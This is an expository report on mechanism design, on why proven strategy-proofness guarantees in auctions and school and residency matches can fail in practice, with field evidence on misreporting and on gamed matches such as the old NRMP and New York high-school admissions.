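# When proven incentive guarantees break down in deployed mechanisms

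## What does a proof of strategy-proofness promise?

Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to write rules for a collective decision when the participants hold the information needed to make it. A city that assigns children to schools does not know which schools families like, and a government that sells radio licences does not know what a licence is worth to each telephone company. Both have to ask, and the families and companies may do better by answering falsely. The problem was mostly theoretical until the 1990s, when, as Li recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), economists began to write the rules for spectrum auctions and for the clearinghouse that places American medical graduates in first hospital jobs. School systems, electricity markets and food banks followed.

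A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports into an outcome and, in some cases, payments. A report may be a ranking of schools or a monetary bid. A truthful report states the participant's true preference or, in an auction, its private value, which is what the item is worth to that bidder. The bidder knows this value and would not revise it on learning what the others think. A misreport is a report that differs from the truth, whether or not it benefits the participant.

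A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting truthfully is at least as good for each participant as any other report, whatever the others report. To write this as an inequality, let $\theta_i$ be participant $i$'s true preferences, $r_i$ any other report it could send, and $r_{-i}$ the reports of everyone else. Let $f$ turn reports into an outcome with its payments, and let $u_i$ measure how much $i$ likes the result, given its true preferences. Then for every $i$, every $\theta_i$, every $r_i$ and every $r_{-i}$,

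$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i, r_{-i});\,\theta_i\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(f(r_i, r_{-i});\,\theta_i\big).$$

Strategy-proofness is a strong guarantee mainly because it covers every $r_{-i}$, so truth must be best even if the others lie, blunder or bid at random. Much of the theory works with a weaker property, under which honesty is best for a participant who expects the others to be honest. *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson, 2007) gives an example in which the difference matters. An object is worth 0 or 80 dollars to its seller and 100 or 20 dollars to a buyer, all equally likely, and a mediator proposes terms based on their separate reports. Myerson's plan makes honesty just barely optimal for a seller who cannot see the buyer's report. But if a seller with a value of 0 learns that the buyer has reported 100, honesty earns 50 dollars, while claiming a value of 80 earns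 80 dollars with probability 5/6, or about 67 on average. In a strategy-proof mechanism, such a leak would give the seller no reason to lie, because truth is best against every report the buyer could make.

Some rules are nearly strategy-proof. For these, *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balcan, Sandholm and Vitercik, 2019) estimates a number $\gamma$, the most that any participant can gain on average by misreporting, where the average is taken over the other participants' possible types.

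### The second-price auction

In a second-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey analysed it in 1961, though stamp dealers had used it as early as 1893.

Suppose a bidder values the item at 40 and considers bidding 50 or 30 instead of 40. For each of these bids, the bidder's gain depends only on the highest rival bid, which the bidder does not know. The table gives the gain for four possible rival bids.

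| Highest rival bid | Bid 30 | Bid 40 (truth) | Bid 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 35 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 45 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding 50 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 40 and 50, and the bidder then pays more than the item is worth. Bidding 30 changes the result only when the best rival bid is between 30 and 40, and the bidder then misses a profitable purchase. The same argument works for any value and any false bid, which completes the proof. Both false bids are dominated by the truthful bid, meaning that they never do better than it and sometimes do worse.

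The argument works because the rivals' bids set the price, and a bidder's own bid only determines whether it buys the item at that price. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so an honest bid of 40 could never earn a profit, and every bidder has reason to bid less than the item is worth to it.

*Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) builds on a general form of this idea. A participant's menu is the set of results they could still obtain once everyone else's reports are fixed. A matching mechanism is strategy-proof exactly when it always gives each participant their favourite result from their menu. Participants can't change their own menus, and reporting honestly gets them the best result available.

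### Deferred acceptance

Matching students to schools usually involves no prices, so prices can't provide the guarantee. In deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, one side applies in order of preference and the other holds its best applicants so far, but no match is final until the end. Suppose three schools have one place each, and the students and schools rank each other as follows.

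| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | South | West |
| Ben | South | North | West |
| Cara | North | West | South |
| North | Ben | Ana | Cara |
| South | Ana | Ben | Cara |
| West | Cara | Ana | Ben |

When the students do the applying, Ana and Cara apply first to North, and Ben applies to South. North holds Ana and rejects Cara, and South holds Ben. Cara then applies to West, which has no other applicants and holds her. Every student now has a place, so the matching becomes final, with Ana at North, Ben at South and Cara at West. The matching is stable, meaning that no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got.

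An honest list is best for the students. No school's early "yes" is final, so applying to a long shot first doesn't hurt a student's chances elsewhere. West treats Cara's application just as it would have if she had applied there first. The full proof is harder than this intuition, but the menu gives a shorter route. Gonczarowski and colleagues find Cara's menu by running the procedure without her and with the schools making the offers. Her menu is every school that ranks her above the student it ends up with in this trial run. Here North ends up with Ben, South with Ana and West with nobody, so West is the only school Cara can get, whatever she writes. A trial run without Ana puts all three schools on her menu, and her honest list gets her North.

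A school can sometimes do better by misreporting its preferences. North got Ana, its second choice. If it instead declares Ana unacceptable, it holds Cara in the first round and rejects Ana, who applies to South. South prefers Ana to Ben, so it drops Ben, who applies to North. North prefers Ben to Cara, so it drops Cara, who goes to West as before. North ends up with Ben, its first choice.

No stable mechanism can remove this possibility altogether. *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (Roth 2007) reviews the proof that no mechanism that always produces stable matchings can make truthful reporting best for everyone on both sides. Letting the schools apply would protect them in this small example, where each has a single place. It would not protect schools with several places, because Roth (1985) proved that no stable procedure makes truthful reporting a dominant strategy for colleges, that is,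 best whatever the others report. The claim that deferred acceptance is strategy-proof therefore covers only one side of the market, and which side depends on who applies.

### Several items, and the revelation principle

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, or VCG auction, extends the second-price idea to bidders who may want several items or packages of them. Each bidder reports a value for every package, written $\hat v_i$ for bidder $i$. The auctioneer picks the allocation $x^*$ with the highest total reported value, and each winner pays the loss that its presence causes the other bidders:

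$$p_i \;=\; \max_{x}\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x_j)\;-\;\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x^*_j).$$

The first term is what the others could have had without $i$, and the second is what they get. Ausubel and Milgrom (2004), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, give an example with two identical items. One bidder offers 12 for one item and 13 for both; the other offers 12 for one and 20 for both. Each wins one item. The first bidder pays 20 − 12 = 8 and the second pays 13 − 12 = 1.

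The proof that truth is best is short. A bidder's gain is its true value for what it wins, plus the reported value of what the others win, minus the first term of the formula, which it cannot influence. The auctioneer chooses the allocation that maximises the sum of *reported* values. If the bidder reports truthfully, that allocation also maximises its gain, so a lie cannot increase its gain. Designers also have little choice about the payment rule, because under weak conditions VCG is the only direct mechanism that makes truth a dominant strategy, always gives the items to those who value them most, and charges losers nothing.

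The revelation principle explains why theorists pay so much attention to mechanisms with honest reports. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, even one in which participants lie, there is another mechanism that asks them directly for their private information, gives the same results and makes honesty an equilibrium. A mediator with everyone's true information can work out the lies they would have told and apply the old rules to those lies, so nobody has a reason to lie to the mediator.

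Myerson's version assumes a trustworthy mediator who hears each person separately and in confidence. A real institution may or may not be able to supply one.

### What the proofs take for granted

These theorems are all correct, but they are about models. In *Auction Research Evolving*, Milgrom (2020) recalls being puzzled at first that the most celebrated results in economics rest on deeply unrealistic assumptions. He came to see the simplification as useful because it exposes forces that detail would hide, provided that whoever applies a theorem then adapts the design to its surroundings. Adapting it requires knowing the theorem's assumptions. This report uses "premise" to mean an assumption that the proof of a guarantee needs but the deployed system may not satisfy. The promise of honest play in these mechanisms depends on seven such premises.

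1. The players are known, and the rules do not change who they are. Suppose one bidder will pay 2 billion dollars for a pair of licences and nothing for one alone, while two smaller bidders will each pay 2 billion for a single licence. Ausubel and Milgrom show that under VCG the smaller bidders win and pay nothing. If they merged before the auction they would pay 2 billion, so they will stay apart unless the merger creates more than 2 billion dollars of new value. Every bid in the story is truthful, and the auction has still distorted a decision.

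2. Reports are the players' only moves. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, separated the legal strategies, which the rules list, from the illegal ones that a participant could also carry out, and called the game with both the "true game". An equilibrium among legal strategies may not survive there. An unmodelled action, something a participant can do in reality that the proof's list of possible moves leaves out, need not be illegal, however. Balcan and colleagues mention buyers who use the bids in one auction to set the terms of later ones, which gives suppliers a reason to misreport today. They also mention bidders who must spend money to find out their own value.

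3. Each player has one identity. The theorem compares one report with another, and a false-name bid, which a participant submits under an additional identity, is outside that comparison.

4. Players make no side deals. Roth has an example with three applicants in which one is bound to end up with his last choice. He can skip his hopeless applications at no cost to himself, and the other two then each get their first choice. A penny from either of them leaves all three better off than honesty did. Group strategy-proofness, in its weak form, rules out only joint misreports from which every member gains without such payments.

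5. Each player cares only about its own outcome and payment. In auctions this means private values, and a payoff equal to value minus price. Ausubel and Milgrom show what a budget does to the result. Bidder A values each of two licences at 1 billion dollars but cannot bid more than 1.2 billion in total. B will pay 800 million for one licence, and C will pay either 1.1 billion or nothing. If C stays out, A should bid under 400 million for a single licence, so as to win both. If C bids, A should go above 800 million to win one. A would owe 800 million either way, well within its budget, and yet it has no bid that is best in both cases. The premise also fails for a spiteful bidder, who is worse off when rivals do well.

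6. The feasibility data are true. Proofs about students take the schools' places and priorities as given. Roth cites a theorem by Tayfun Sönmez that no stable mechanism makes it a dominant strategy for a college always to reveal its true capacity. Misreported feasibility covers this and any other false or selective data about what is possible.

7. The operator follows the rules. Hurwicz observed that the usual argument about equilibrium takes for granted some machinery that really does produce the stated outcome. A bidder in a sealed second-price auction cannot check that the second-highest bid is genuine, which is the worry behind research on credible auctions, whose operators cannot gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder could detect.

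Specialists have known most of this for decades. *Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) reviews the use of Vickrey auctions among software agents and lists colluding bidders, lying auctioneers and values that are not private as problems. It adds that proxy agents, which bid on someone's behalf, fail to bring about truth-telling.

### Three kinds of breakdown

Even when every premise holds, the theorem shows only which report is best, and people may send a different one. Gonczarowski and colleagues note that participants in strategy-proof mechanisms often make dominated choices, perhaps because they do not see that the mechanism is strategy-proof. The standard description of deferred acceptance does not make this property easy to see. Li's stricter standard, obvious strategy-proofness, requires that the worst result of truthful play be at least as good as the best result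 of any deviation, compared at the point where the two first differ.

A guarantee can therefore break down in three ways. In the first, the deployed rules were never strategy-proof, so no theorem covered them and no premise failed. Li names two organisations that wrongly told participants that their rules were strategy-proof, the American residency match before its redesign and Google in its early advertising auctions, and believes both made honest mistakes.

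In other cases, the rules were strategy-proof under an assumption that failed. Participants or operators then gain in some way that the proof left out. They may do so without misreporting any preference, like the two bidders who decline to merge, in which case an audit that looked only for dishonest bids would find nothing.

People sometimes misreport even when the rules are strategy-proof and the proof's premises hold. They gain nothing by it and may lose a lot.

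These three cases are hard to tell apart because an observer sees the ranking or the bid but seldom the preference behind it. A family that leaves a popular school off its list may be responding shrewdly to rules that penalize listing it, or may be giving up a chance of a place for no gain. Each case needs a different remedy. Rules that were never strategy-proof need to be replaced, or at least described honestly. If a premise of the proof fails, the remedy is a wider model or someone to enforce the premise. Better explanation helps people who misreport for no gain, but telling people to report truthfully would be bad advice for anyone who has correctly spotted a gap in the rules.

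## Do people report truthfully when it is provably best?

A few admission systems let applicants rank the same program twice, once with a scholarship and once without, so researchers can spot a false ranking without knowing the applicant's true preferences. Hardly anyone would prefer the version without a scholarship, so an applicant who ranks it higher, or lists only the unfunded one, has almost certainly misreported.

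### The same place, with and without funding

Israeli graduate programmes in psychology adopted a form of applicant-proposing deferred acceptance in 2014. Applicants ranked programmes together with their terms, so someone could put programme A with a scholarship first, programme B second and programme A without a scholarship third. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, two of whom had proposed the new system, examined the lists from the first two years in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*. The organisers had worked hard to explain the system. Every email to applicants advised them to rank truthfully, and anyone who listed a programme under only one set of terms saw a warning on the screen. Departments never saw the lists, so applicants could not impress them by seeming indifferent to money. The scholarships ranged from about $2,000 to more than $23,000 a year.

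Of the 704 lists that included an unfunded place in a programme that also offered funded ones, 137 (19.5%) ranked the funded place lower or omitted it. The two errors were about equally common. Some of these applicants may have had a reason to dislike scholarships, but a general dislike cannot explain 24 of the 289 lists that covered at least two such programmes, because they put the funded place higher in one programme and not in another. The count also excludes ordinary misreports, such as ranking a safe programme above a favourite. The published version of the study, *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2021), adds that surveys suggest those are common too.

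Hungary provides a much larger test. About 100,000 people a year apply to its universities through one clearinghouse, which also uses deferred acceptance, and most programmes are offered both with and without free tuition. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices affected the outcome, at an average cost of 6,600 dollars. Averaged over all these choices, including the harmless ones, the loss was roughly 800 to 1,200 dollars, in a country where the minimum wage in 2013 was about 4,000 dollars a year.

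An earlier draft, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2018), explains the range. The lower figure covers applicants who paid for a programme although their score would have got them the free version. The higher figure also includes applicants who left out a waiver they qualified for, or ranked it too low, but got into something higher on their list.

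The Hungarian rules are not strictly strategy-proof. Applicants pay a small fee for extra programmes, and lists have had a maximum length since 2012. Either can be a sensible reason to leave a programme out. But both apply per programme, so neither is a reason to leave out the tuition-free version of a programme already on the list. Some applicants may have misunderstood the fee, so Shorrer and Sóvágó looked at people who had listed at least four places in no more than three programmes and must have noticed that the second version added no fee. Of these, 7.9% still made the error.

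The Hungarian rate looks lower than the Israeli one only because the two studies count differently. Most Hungarian applicants list only free places, so they cannot make this error. Among Hungarian lists with at least one paid place, the rate was 27%.

### Asking new doctors, and testing them

Ignorance and low stakes are less convincing explanations for misreporting among American medical graduates. They are highly educated, the match determines where they will spend years of their lives, and its website includes advice to rank honestly. The modern algorithm has small complications for couples, but simulations suggest that at most nine of the 20,000 or more applicants in a year could gain by misreporting.

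Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, surveyed students at 23 medical schools in 2012, after they had submitted their lists but before they knew the results. 17% said they had not reported the exact order of their true preferences. Only 5% said they had chosen their list strategically, and two people said they had made a mistake. Most of the others gave reasons such as a partner's job or a preferred city. Those students may have reported truthfully but taken "preferences" to mean professional ones, so 17% is probably too high an estimate of strategic misreporting in this group.

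Surveys can also undercount false reports. When Hassidim and colleagues telephoned Israeli applicants after the 2015 match, they reached 53 who had submitted an obviously false list, and only 29 of them acknowledged it.

A task with known payoffs avoids both problems. Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, recruited 1,714 students who had recently submitted their real lists. Each student applied to five imaginary residency programmes in a simulated match that used the same algorithm as the real one. Students received a gift card worth 50 dollars for a place at the best programme, 7.50 dollars for a place at the worst, and 5 dollars for no place. Every student had some chance at every programme, so ranking the programmes in any order other than highest to lowest value reduced expected earnings.

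Even so, 23.3% of the students submitted such a list. They earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest, but part of that gap arose because students randomly assigned low test scores both earned less and misreported more. Misreporting in the experiment seems to reflect real behavior, since 33% of the students who said they had misreported in the actual match also did so in the experiment, compared with 22.6% of the others.

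### Why people misreport

One explanation is that following the proof requires people to think through cases they cannot see. In the classic laboratory study, Kagel, Harstad and Levin (1987) told each subject what a virtual prize was worth to them in cash, so the researchers knew every bidder's true value. Some subjects bid in second-price auctions and others in ascending auctions, where the price climbs until only one bidder is left. In theory these are the same game, because a bidder in an ascending auction is in effect choosing the price at which to give up. Li reports that the final price matched the theory in 76% of the ascending auctions and at most 20% of the second-price ones, and that the gap remained after thirty rounds of practice. Later experiments have replicated the result many times.

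Bidders in a sealed auction can easily see that bidding above their own value wins more often, but they are less likely to notice that the extra wins all lose money. In an ascending auction, they can see that buying would mean a loss once the price passes their value.

Reasoning ability also matters in matching, but modestly. In the residency experiment, students who scored one standard deviation higher on a logic test were three percentage points more likely to rank truthfully. Hungarian applicants with better numeracy also made fewer dominated choices.

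The error rate can change sharply when the applicants have hardly changed, so ability cannot be the whole explanation. In December 2011 the Hungarian government cut tuition waivers for the next year's students. Free places fell from 4,900 to 250 in business and economics, from 1,300 to 300 in law, and from 2,100 to 1,000 in social sciences, while other fields together lost about 7%. From 2011 to 2013, the share of final-year school pupils' applications that included a dominated choice rose from 5.5% to 24.7% in those three fields and barely changed in the others.

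Shorrer and Sóvágó considered two other explanations for this jump. Applicants who could not afford to pay may have stopped applying in those fields, raising the error rate among those who remained. Under the worst-case assumptions, this explains about half of the rise. The government had also begun to require students with waivers to work in Hungary after graduating or repay the money, which might have made a free place less attractive. But that rule applied in every field, and errors did not increase in medicine, whose graduates are known for emigrating. *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, a 2024 paper by the same two economists, confirms the link between dominated choices and tougher competition for waivers.

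The most likely reason for the link is that people take less care over a choice they expect to make no difference. An applicant who is certain to miss the cut-off for a waiver loses nothing by leaving it off the list. Hassidim and colleagues found supporting evidence when they reanalysed a laboratory experiment by Li in which four people ranked four cash prizes after each had learned a random priority score. In a later draft of their paper, they estimate that the same person was about three times as likely to misreport with the lowest score as with the highest. Because the scores were random, differences in ability cannot explain this.

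But many of these errors were expensive, so the people who made them must often have been too pessimistic. The Hungarian calendar makes this more likely. Applicants submit their lists in February, before they sit their last exams or get their final grades. In July they may reorder the list or remove places but not add any. Someone who leaves out a waiver in February and then does unexpectedly well cannot put it back.

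Pessimism is a better explanation for leaving a place out than for listing it in the wrong position. Someone who thinks a scholarship is out of reach has little reason to list it below the unfunded place. Yet about half of the false Israeli lists had this order, and most of the false lists in the residency experiment contained all five programmes in the wrong order. These people seem to have believed that ranking a programme higher improves their chances of getting in. In the 2014 Israeli survey, 18% of respondents saw a strategic advantage in ranking attainable programmes higher, although the question included a reminder that there was none. Most of these respondents could not say what the advantage was.

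There is much less evidence that people misreport because they distrust the organisers. In the residency experiment, 97.3% of students trusted the real match to run its algorithm honestly, and the rest were not significantly more likely to misreport. Many more, 63.4%, doubted that other students would rank truthfully, but that made no difference either. Hungarian applicants can check the result themselves because the clearinghouse publishes the minimum score for every place.

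Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, is harder to dismiss. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022) argue that it may explain choices that only seem dominated. The argument can be put in a simple form. Suppose an applicant is sure of an unfunded place and, if she lists the funded one, has a probability $p$ of getting it and gaining an extra $v$. Listing it is worth $pv$ on average, but it also gives her something to hope for. If she compares what she gets with what she might have got, the expected disappointment exceeds the expected pleasant surprise by $\Lambda p(1-p)v$, where $\Lambda$ measures how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. The overall effect of listing the funded place is

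$$pv\,\big[1-\Lambda(1-p)\big],$$

which is negative when $p$ is below $1-1/\Lambda$. With $\Lambda = 1.5$, she is better off leaving the scholarship out whenever her chance is less than one in three.

The omission is not a mistake for people who care about their hopes as well as their results. Deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof for them, because the proof assumes that people care only about their results. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested a related idea by asking half of their students, before they ranked programmes, to name the one where they expected to end up. The question had no detectable effect, although a reminder may not do much to change what people hope for. The Hungarian reform cannot show whether omissions are mistakes, because loss aversion also predicts more omissions when waivers become scarce. One point against loss aversion is that Hungarian applicants learn their own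 scores and can look up the cut-offs, so they can find out whether they would have won a waiver even if they left it off their list.

The evidence best supports explaining misreporting as a mixture of mistaken pessimism and a false belief about how the procedure treats a high ranking. It is still unclear how much loss aversion contributes.

### Who loses, and who gains

Cities and universities adopted strategy-proof mechanisms partly for fairness. If honesty is the best strategy, a family that cannot afford strategic advice should do as well as one that can. But if some people misreport anyway, those who understand the rules still have an advantage. In the residency experiment, students who had taken advice from the match's website were 12 percentage points more likely to rank truthfully. Women were eight points more likely than men to misreport, although in Rees-Jones's earlier survey men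 more often said they had been strategic.

In Israel, the errors were concentrated among applicants with little to lose. Applicants whom no programme would admit were about twice as likely as others to submit an obviously false list. Of the 130 people with such lists in the main analysis, at least three and at most ten lost a scholarship.

The Hungarian applicants who lost out were less typical. Weaker students made more dominated choices, but so did students from richer families, who perhaps cared less about the money. An unclaimed waiver goes to the next applicant in line. Shorrer and Sóvágó traced 2,013 errors that had certainly lost someone a waiver and found that the people who benefited were poorer on average than those who had made the errors. Without the error, 663 of those who benefited would have had no university place, because many poorer applicants list only free places. Correcting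 everybody's list would therefore have moved money from poorer students to richer ones. That outcome depends on who makes the errors in Hungary, and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere.

### Inferring preferences from ranked lists

Economists and school officials use ranked lists to work out which schools families want, and they usually cite strategy-proofness as the reason to take the lists at face value. The errors above are a problem for this work because they aren't random: people tend to drop or demote the places that are hardest to get. Many cities give children priority at nearby schools, so a family that leaves out a popular school across town may expect to be turned away. An analyst who takes the list literally will then overestimate how much the family cares about distance.

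How researchers interpret school-choice lists can depend on whether they assume the lists are truthful. In a field experiment in Mexico City, Bobba and Frisancho told some pupils how well they were likely to do in the exam that determines priority for high schools. Pupils who had underestimated themselves then listed more academic schools. Bobba and Frisancho concluded that these pupils had learned about their own ability and now wanted a different kind of education. Hassidim and colleagues find it more plausible that the pupils had learned about their chances of admission and stopped leaving out schools they had wanted all along. Researchers cannot tell from the lists alone which explanation is right.

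Artemov, Che and He (2017) propose a way to estimate preferences without assuming that applicants' lists are truthful, but it is meant for applicants who know their chances of admission. Hungarian applicants submit their rankings before they know their scores, and many evidently guess wrong.

### Mechanisms in which honesty is easier to see

One remedy is to change the mechanism so that nobody has to reason case by case. Li proposed obvious strategy-proofness for this purpose in 2017. It requires the worst result of truthful play to be at least as good as the best result of any deviation.

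The ascending auction passes this test. Suppose a bidder values the item at 40 and the price is 30. Truthful play means staying in, and the worst outcome is winning nothing and paying nothing. Quitting also earns nothing, so it cannot be better. Once the price is above 40, quitting earns nothing, and staying in can only earn nothing or lose money. The sealed second-price auction fails the test because an honest bid of 40 may win nothing, while a bid of 50 may earn a profit of 15 if the highest rival bid is 25. The honest bid would earn the same profit against that rival, but a bidder only sees this by comparing the two bids case by case.

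Obvious strategy-proofness also protects against some collusion. Every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof, meaning that no group can deviate from truthful play together and make every member better off. If a group could, the first member to deviate would get a better result than one that truthful play could have brought, which the definition of obvious strategy-proofness rules out.

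Experiments suggest that obvious strategy-proofness helps outside auctions as well. In a random priority mechanism, people choose from a set of goods in random order. The mechanism is strategy-proof whether they submit ranked lists in advance or take turns choosing from what is left, but only the turn-taking version is obviously strategy-proof. In Li's experiment, with four players and four prizes, 64% of games ended as the theory predicts when players submitted lists and 93% did when they took turns. Loss aversion might account for some of the difference, since people who take turns can't be disappointed by getting a prize low on a list they submitted.

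This remedy is not generally available for the matches described above. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2018) proved that no stable matching mechanism is obviously strategy-proof in general. An applicant who submits an honest list might get her third choice, while a list headed by her second choice might get her the second, so the worst result of honesty is worse than the best result of lying. Replacing the list with a sequence of questions cannot remove this difficulty in every case. It can when all schools rank applicants in the same order, for instance by a single exam score. Deferred acceptance then amounts to letting applicants choose in order of their scores, and a school system could ask them one at a time if it could manage the logistics.

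Some obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are still hard to play. In a chess position where White can force a win, the winning strategy meets the definition, but strong players often miss it because it requires planning many moves ahead. Pycia and Troyan (2023) therefore proposed stricter standards that limit how far ahead a player needs to look. An ascending auction requires only one step of foresight. A bidder who values the item at $40 can safely stay in at $1 while planning to quit at $2, then make the same kind of plan again at $2.

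### Better explanations

Organisers who cannot change the mechanism can try to explain it better. They can explain how the procedure works or why honesty is safe, and *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) sets out an experiment that separates the two. Some participants learn the steps of deferred acceptance, either in the traditional way or through the menu of schools open to each applicant. Others learn about strategy-proofness. The experimenters then measure separately whether participants can follow the description, whether they understand that honesty is best, and whether they rank truthfully.

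In a field experiment on top trading cycles, a different strategy-proof matching procedure, Guillen and Hakimov found that telling people honesty was best made them more truthful, while explaining how the procedure worked did not. Descriptions can also affect behavior in auctions. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) found that people bid more truthfully in a second-price auction when the description highlighted the auction's similarity to an ascending one.

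Advice has limits, however. The Israeli organisers repeatedly told applicants that honesty was best, yet about a fifth of the relevant lists were still false. The source of the advice also seems to matter. In the residency experiment, students who had used the match's website did better even after Rees-Jones and Skowronek allowed for other differences, but students who had taken advice from fellow students did not. This is only a correlation, and careful students may be more likely to read the website.

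Organisers can also change how they present the results. Hungary tells applicants that they will get the highest place on their list whose minimum score they meet. This makes it fairly plain that a false order cannot help. Only about 1% of Hungarian lists put a paid place above the free version, and Shorrer and Sóvágó think this is because of the minimum scores. Most of the remaining errors were omissions, which this presentation does little to prevent.

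For omissions, they suggest letting applicants see their scores before they rank, as a growing number of Chinese provinces do. An applicant who knew she was close to the minimum score for a waiver would have good reason to list it. One who knew she was far below the minimum might still leave it out, but that would rarely hurt her.

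## How have school and residency matches been gamed?

Li notes that the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), the American residency match, wrongly told applicants before its redesign in the 1990s that honest ranking was their best strategy. The program used deferred acceptance with hospitals making the offers, which does not guarantee that honest ranking is best for applicants.

The earlier example of Ana, Ben and Cara shows how an applicant could gain by listing fewer schools. If the schools make the offers, North offers its place to Ben, South to Ana and West to Cara. Each student keeps their only offer, so Ana ends up at South, her second choice. But if Ana lists only North, she turns South down. South then offers its place to Ben, who prefers it to North and switches. North makes its next offer to Ana, who gets her first choice.

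In a market without couples, any applicant who can gain by misreporting their preferences to a hospital-proposing algorithm can do so by ending their list early, according to a proof reviewed in Roth and Peranson's *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999). The best job they can get this way is the one the applicant-proposing version would have given them. They have to know exactly where to stop, because a list that ends one hospital too early leaves them with no job.

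### The dispute and the redesign

The match's best-known critic was Kevin Williams. The Sheriff of Sodium's *The Match, Part 3* (2020), a physician's blog post that sides with Williams, describes a decade of rejected papers on how the algorithm favoured hospitals. According to the post, journal editors sent the papers to reviewers with ties to the match, including Roth. The match's defence was that the criticism applied only to a "simple" model, without couples and other complications. The blogger adds in *1979 NRMP Matching Example* that the match's own directory once printed an example that clearly showed the disadvantage to students.

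In 1995 *Academic Medicine* published both sides of the argument. Peranson and Randlett (1995), in *The NRMP matching algorithm revisited*, assessed whether the algorithm still served its purpose, and Williams took the other side. Student organisations and Ralph Nader's group Public Citizen then demanded a new algorithm, more accurate advice, or both. The match's board commissioned a redesign that autumn, adopted an applicant-proposing algorithm in May 1997, and first used it in March 1998.

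Roth and Peranson, who designed the new algorithm, estimated how many people could have gamed each version. They took the real lists from five years and removed from each applicant's list the job the applicant had got and everything ranked below it. They ran the match with these shorter lists, restored the full lists of applicants who had not gained, and repeated this until the number who gained stopped changing. The results are upper limits, since some of the remaining applicants may have benefited from other people's shorter lists.

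| Year | Applicants | Could gain, old algorithm | Could gain, new algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 12 | 0 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 22 | 0 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 13 | 2 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 16 | 2 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 11 | 9 |

So the false assurance was bad advice for at most 22 people a year. The submitted lists may already have been strategic, which would hide the true scope for gaming, so Roth and Peranson also simulated markets in which they knew everyone's real preferences. When applicants could interview everywhere, the two algorithms gave more than 90% of them different jobs once the market had 1,000 places. With 15 interviews each and more than 10,000 places, the figure fell below 0.1%, even when preferences were uncorrelated. The old advice was therefore nearly right, but only because doctors can attend so few interviews, not because of the proof that the match seemed to rely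 on.

### Why couples leave a gap

The new algorithm's column totals 13 applicants who might have gained, out of about 111,000, in line with Li's figure of roughly 1 chance in 10,000 of a profitable deviation. These gains are possible because some applicants want linked jobs. About 4% apply as couples, who rank pairs of positions. In the years studied, another 8% to 12% needed a first-year post to go with a second-year one.

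In ordinary deferred acceptance, a hospital gives up an applicant it is holding only for one it prefers, so it never wants back anyone it has rejected. When couples apply together, a hospital can also lose an applicant because another hospital has rejected that applicant's spouse, and it may then want someone it has already turned away. The algorithm has to go back and repair the match, and an applicant can sometimes gain by triggering the repair.

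| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | A | C | B |
| Eli | E | B | |
| Fay and Gus | A and B | D and E | |
| A | Fay | Dana | |
| B | Dana | Eli | Gus |
| C | Dana | | |
| D | Fay | | |
| E | Gus | Eli | |

The new algorithm places single applicants before couples. It first matches Dana to program A and Eli to program E. Fay and Gus then apply as a couple to A and B, and A drops Dana for Fay. Dana goes to C, her second choice, and the match is stable.

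If Dana instead misreports her preferences by listing B above C, she applies to B after A rejects her, and B accepts her in place of Gus. Fay and Gus have to leave together, so they move to D and E, and Gus takes Eli's place at E. Dana then moves to her first choice, A, where Fay has left a place, and Eli takes B. The couple cannot return, because B prefers Eli to Gus.

Under any algorithm that always finds a stable matching when one exists, somebody in this market can gain by lying. The honest lists allow two stable matchings. If the designer chose the one that assigns Dana to A, Fay and Gus could list only A and B, and the only stable matching would then give them their favourite pair. In practice Dana would need to know the couple's list, Eli's list and the hospitals' rankings, so advising real applicants to be honest is reasonable.

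### Hidden seats in New York

Both schools and families gamed New York City's high-school admissions system. Until 2003, nearly 100,000 students a year applied to at most five of more than 500 programmes, and the schools sent offers in three rounds of letters. Schools could see how each student had ranked them, and some favoured those who had put them first. The system was not strategy-proof, and the city's directory told families to consider the competition for each place. About 30,000 students a year ended up at a school they had not listed.

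Some principals also understated how many places they had. A deputy chancellor later described a school with room for 100 new pupils that "might have declared only 40 seats" and filled the other 60 outside the process. In *The New York City High School Match*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth report that a substantial number of schools apparently hid capacity, but they give no count. The three economists advised the city on its new system, and the hidden seats helped persuade them that schools were acting strategically and that the design had to respect schools' preferences.

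Principals benefited from hiding seats because the old process ran out of time to place everyone. Half of the applicants got no offer in the first round, and good students could still be without a suitable place when the offer letters stopped. A principal who had held back seats could then choose among those students.

Student-proposing deferred acceptance, which the city adopted for students entering in 2004, was supposed to remove most of this motive. Its result is stable, so if a school declares all its seats, any student it would have preferred to one it admitted already has a place she likes at least as much. The principal therefore has no such student to recruit after the match.

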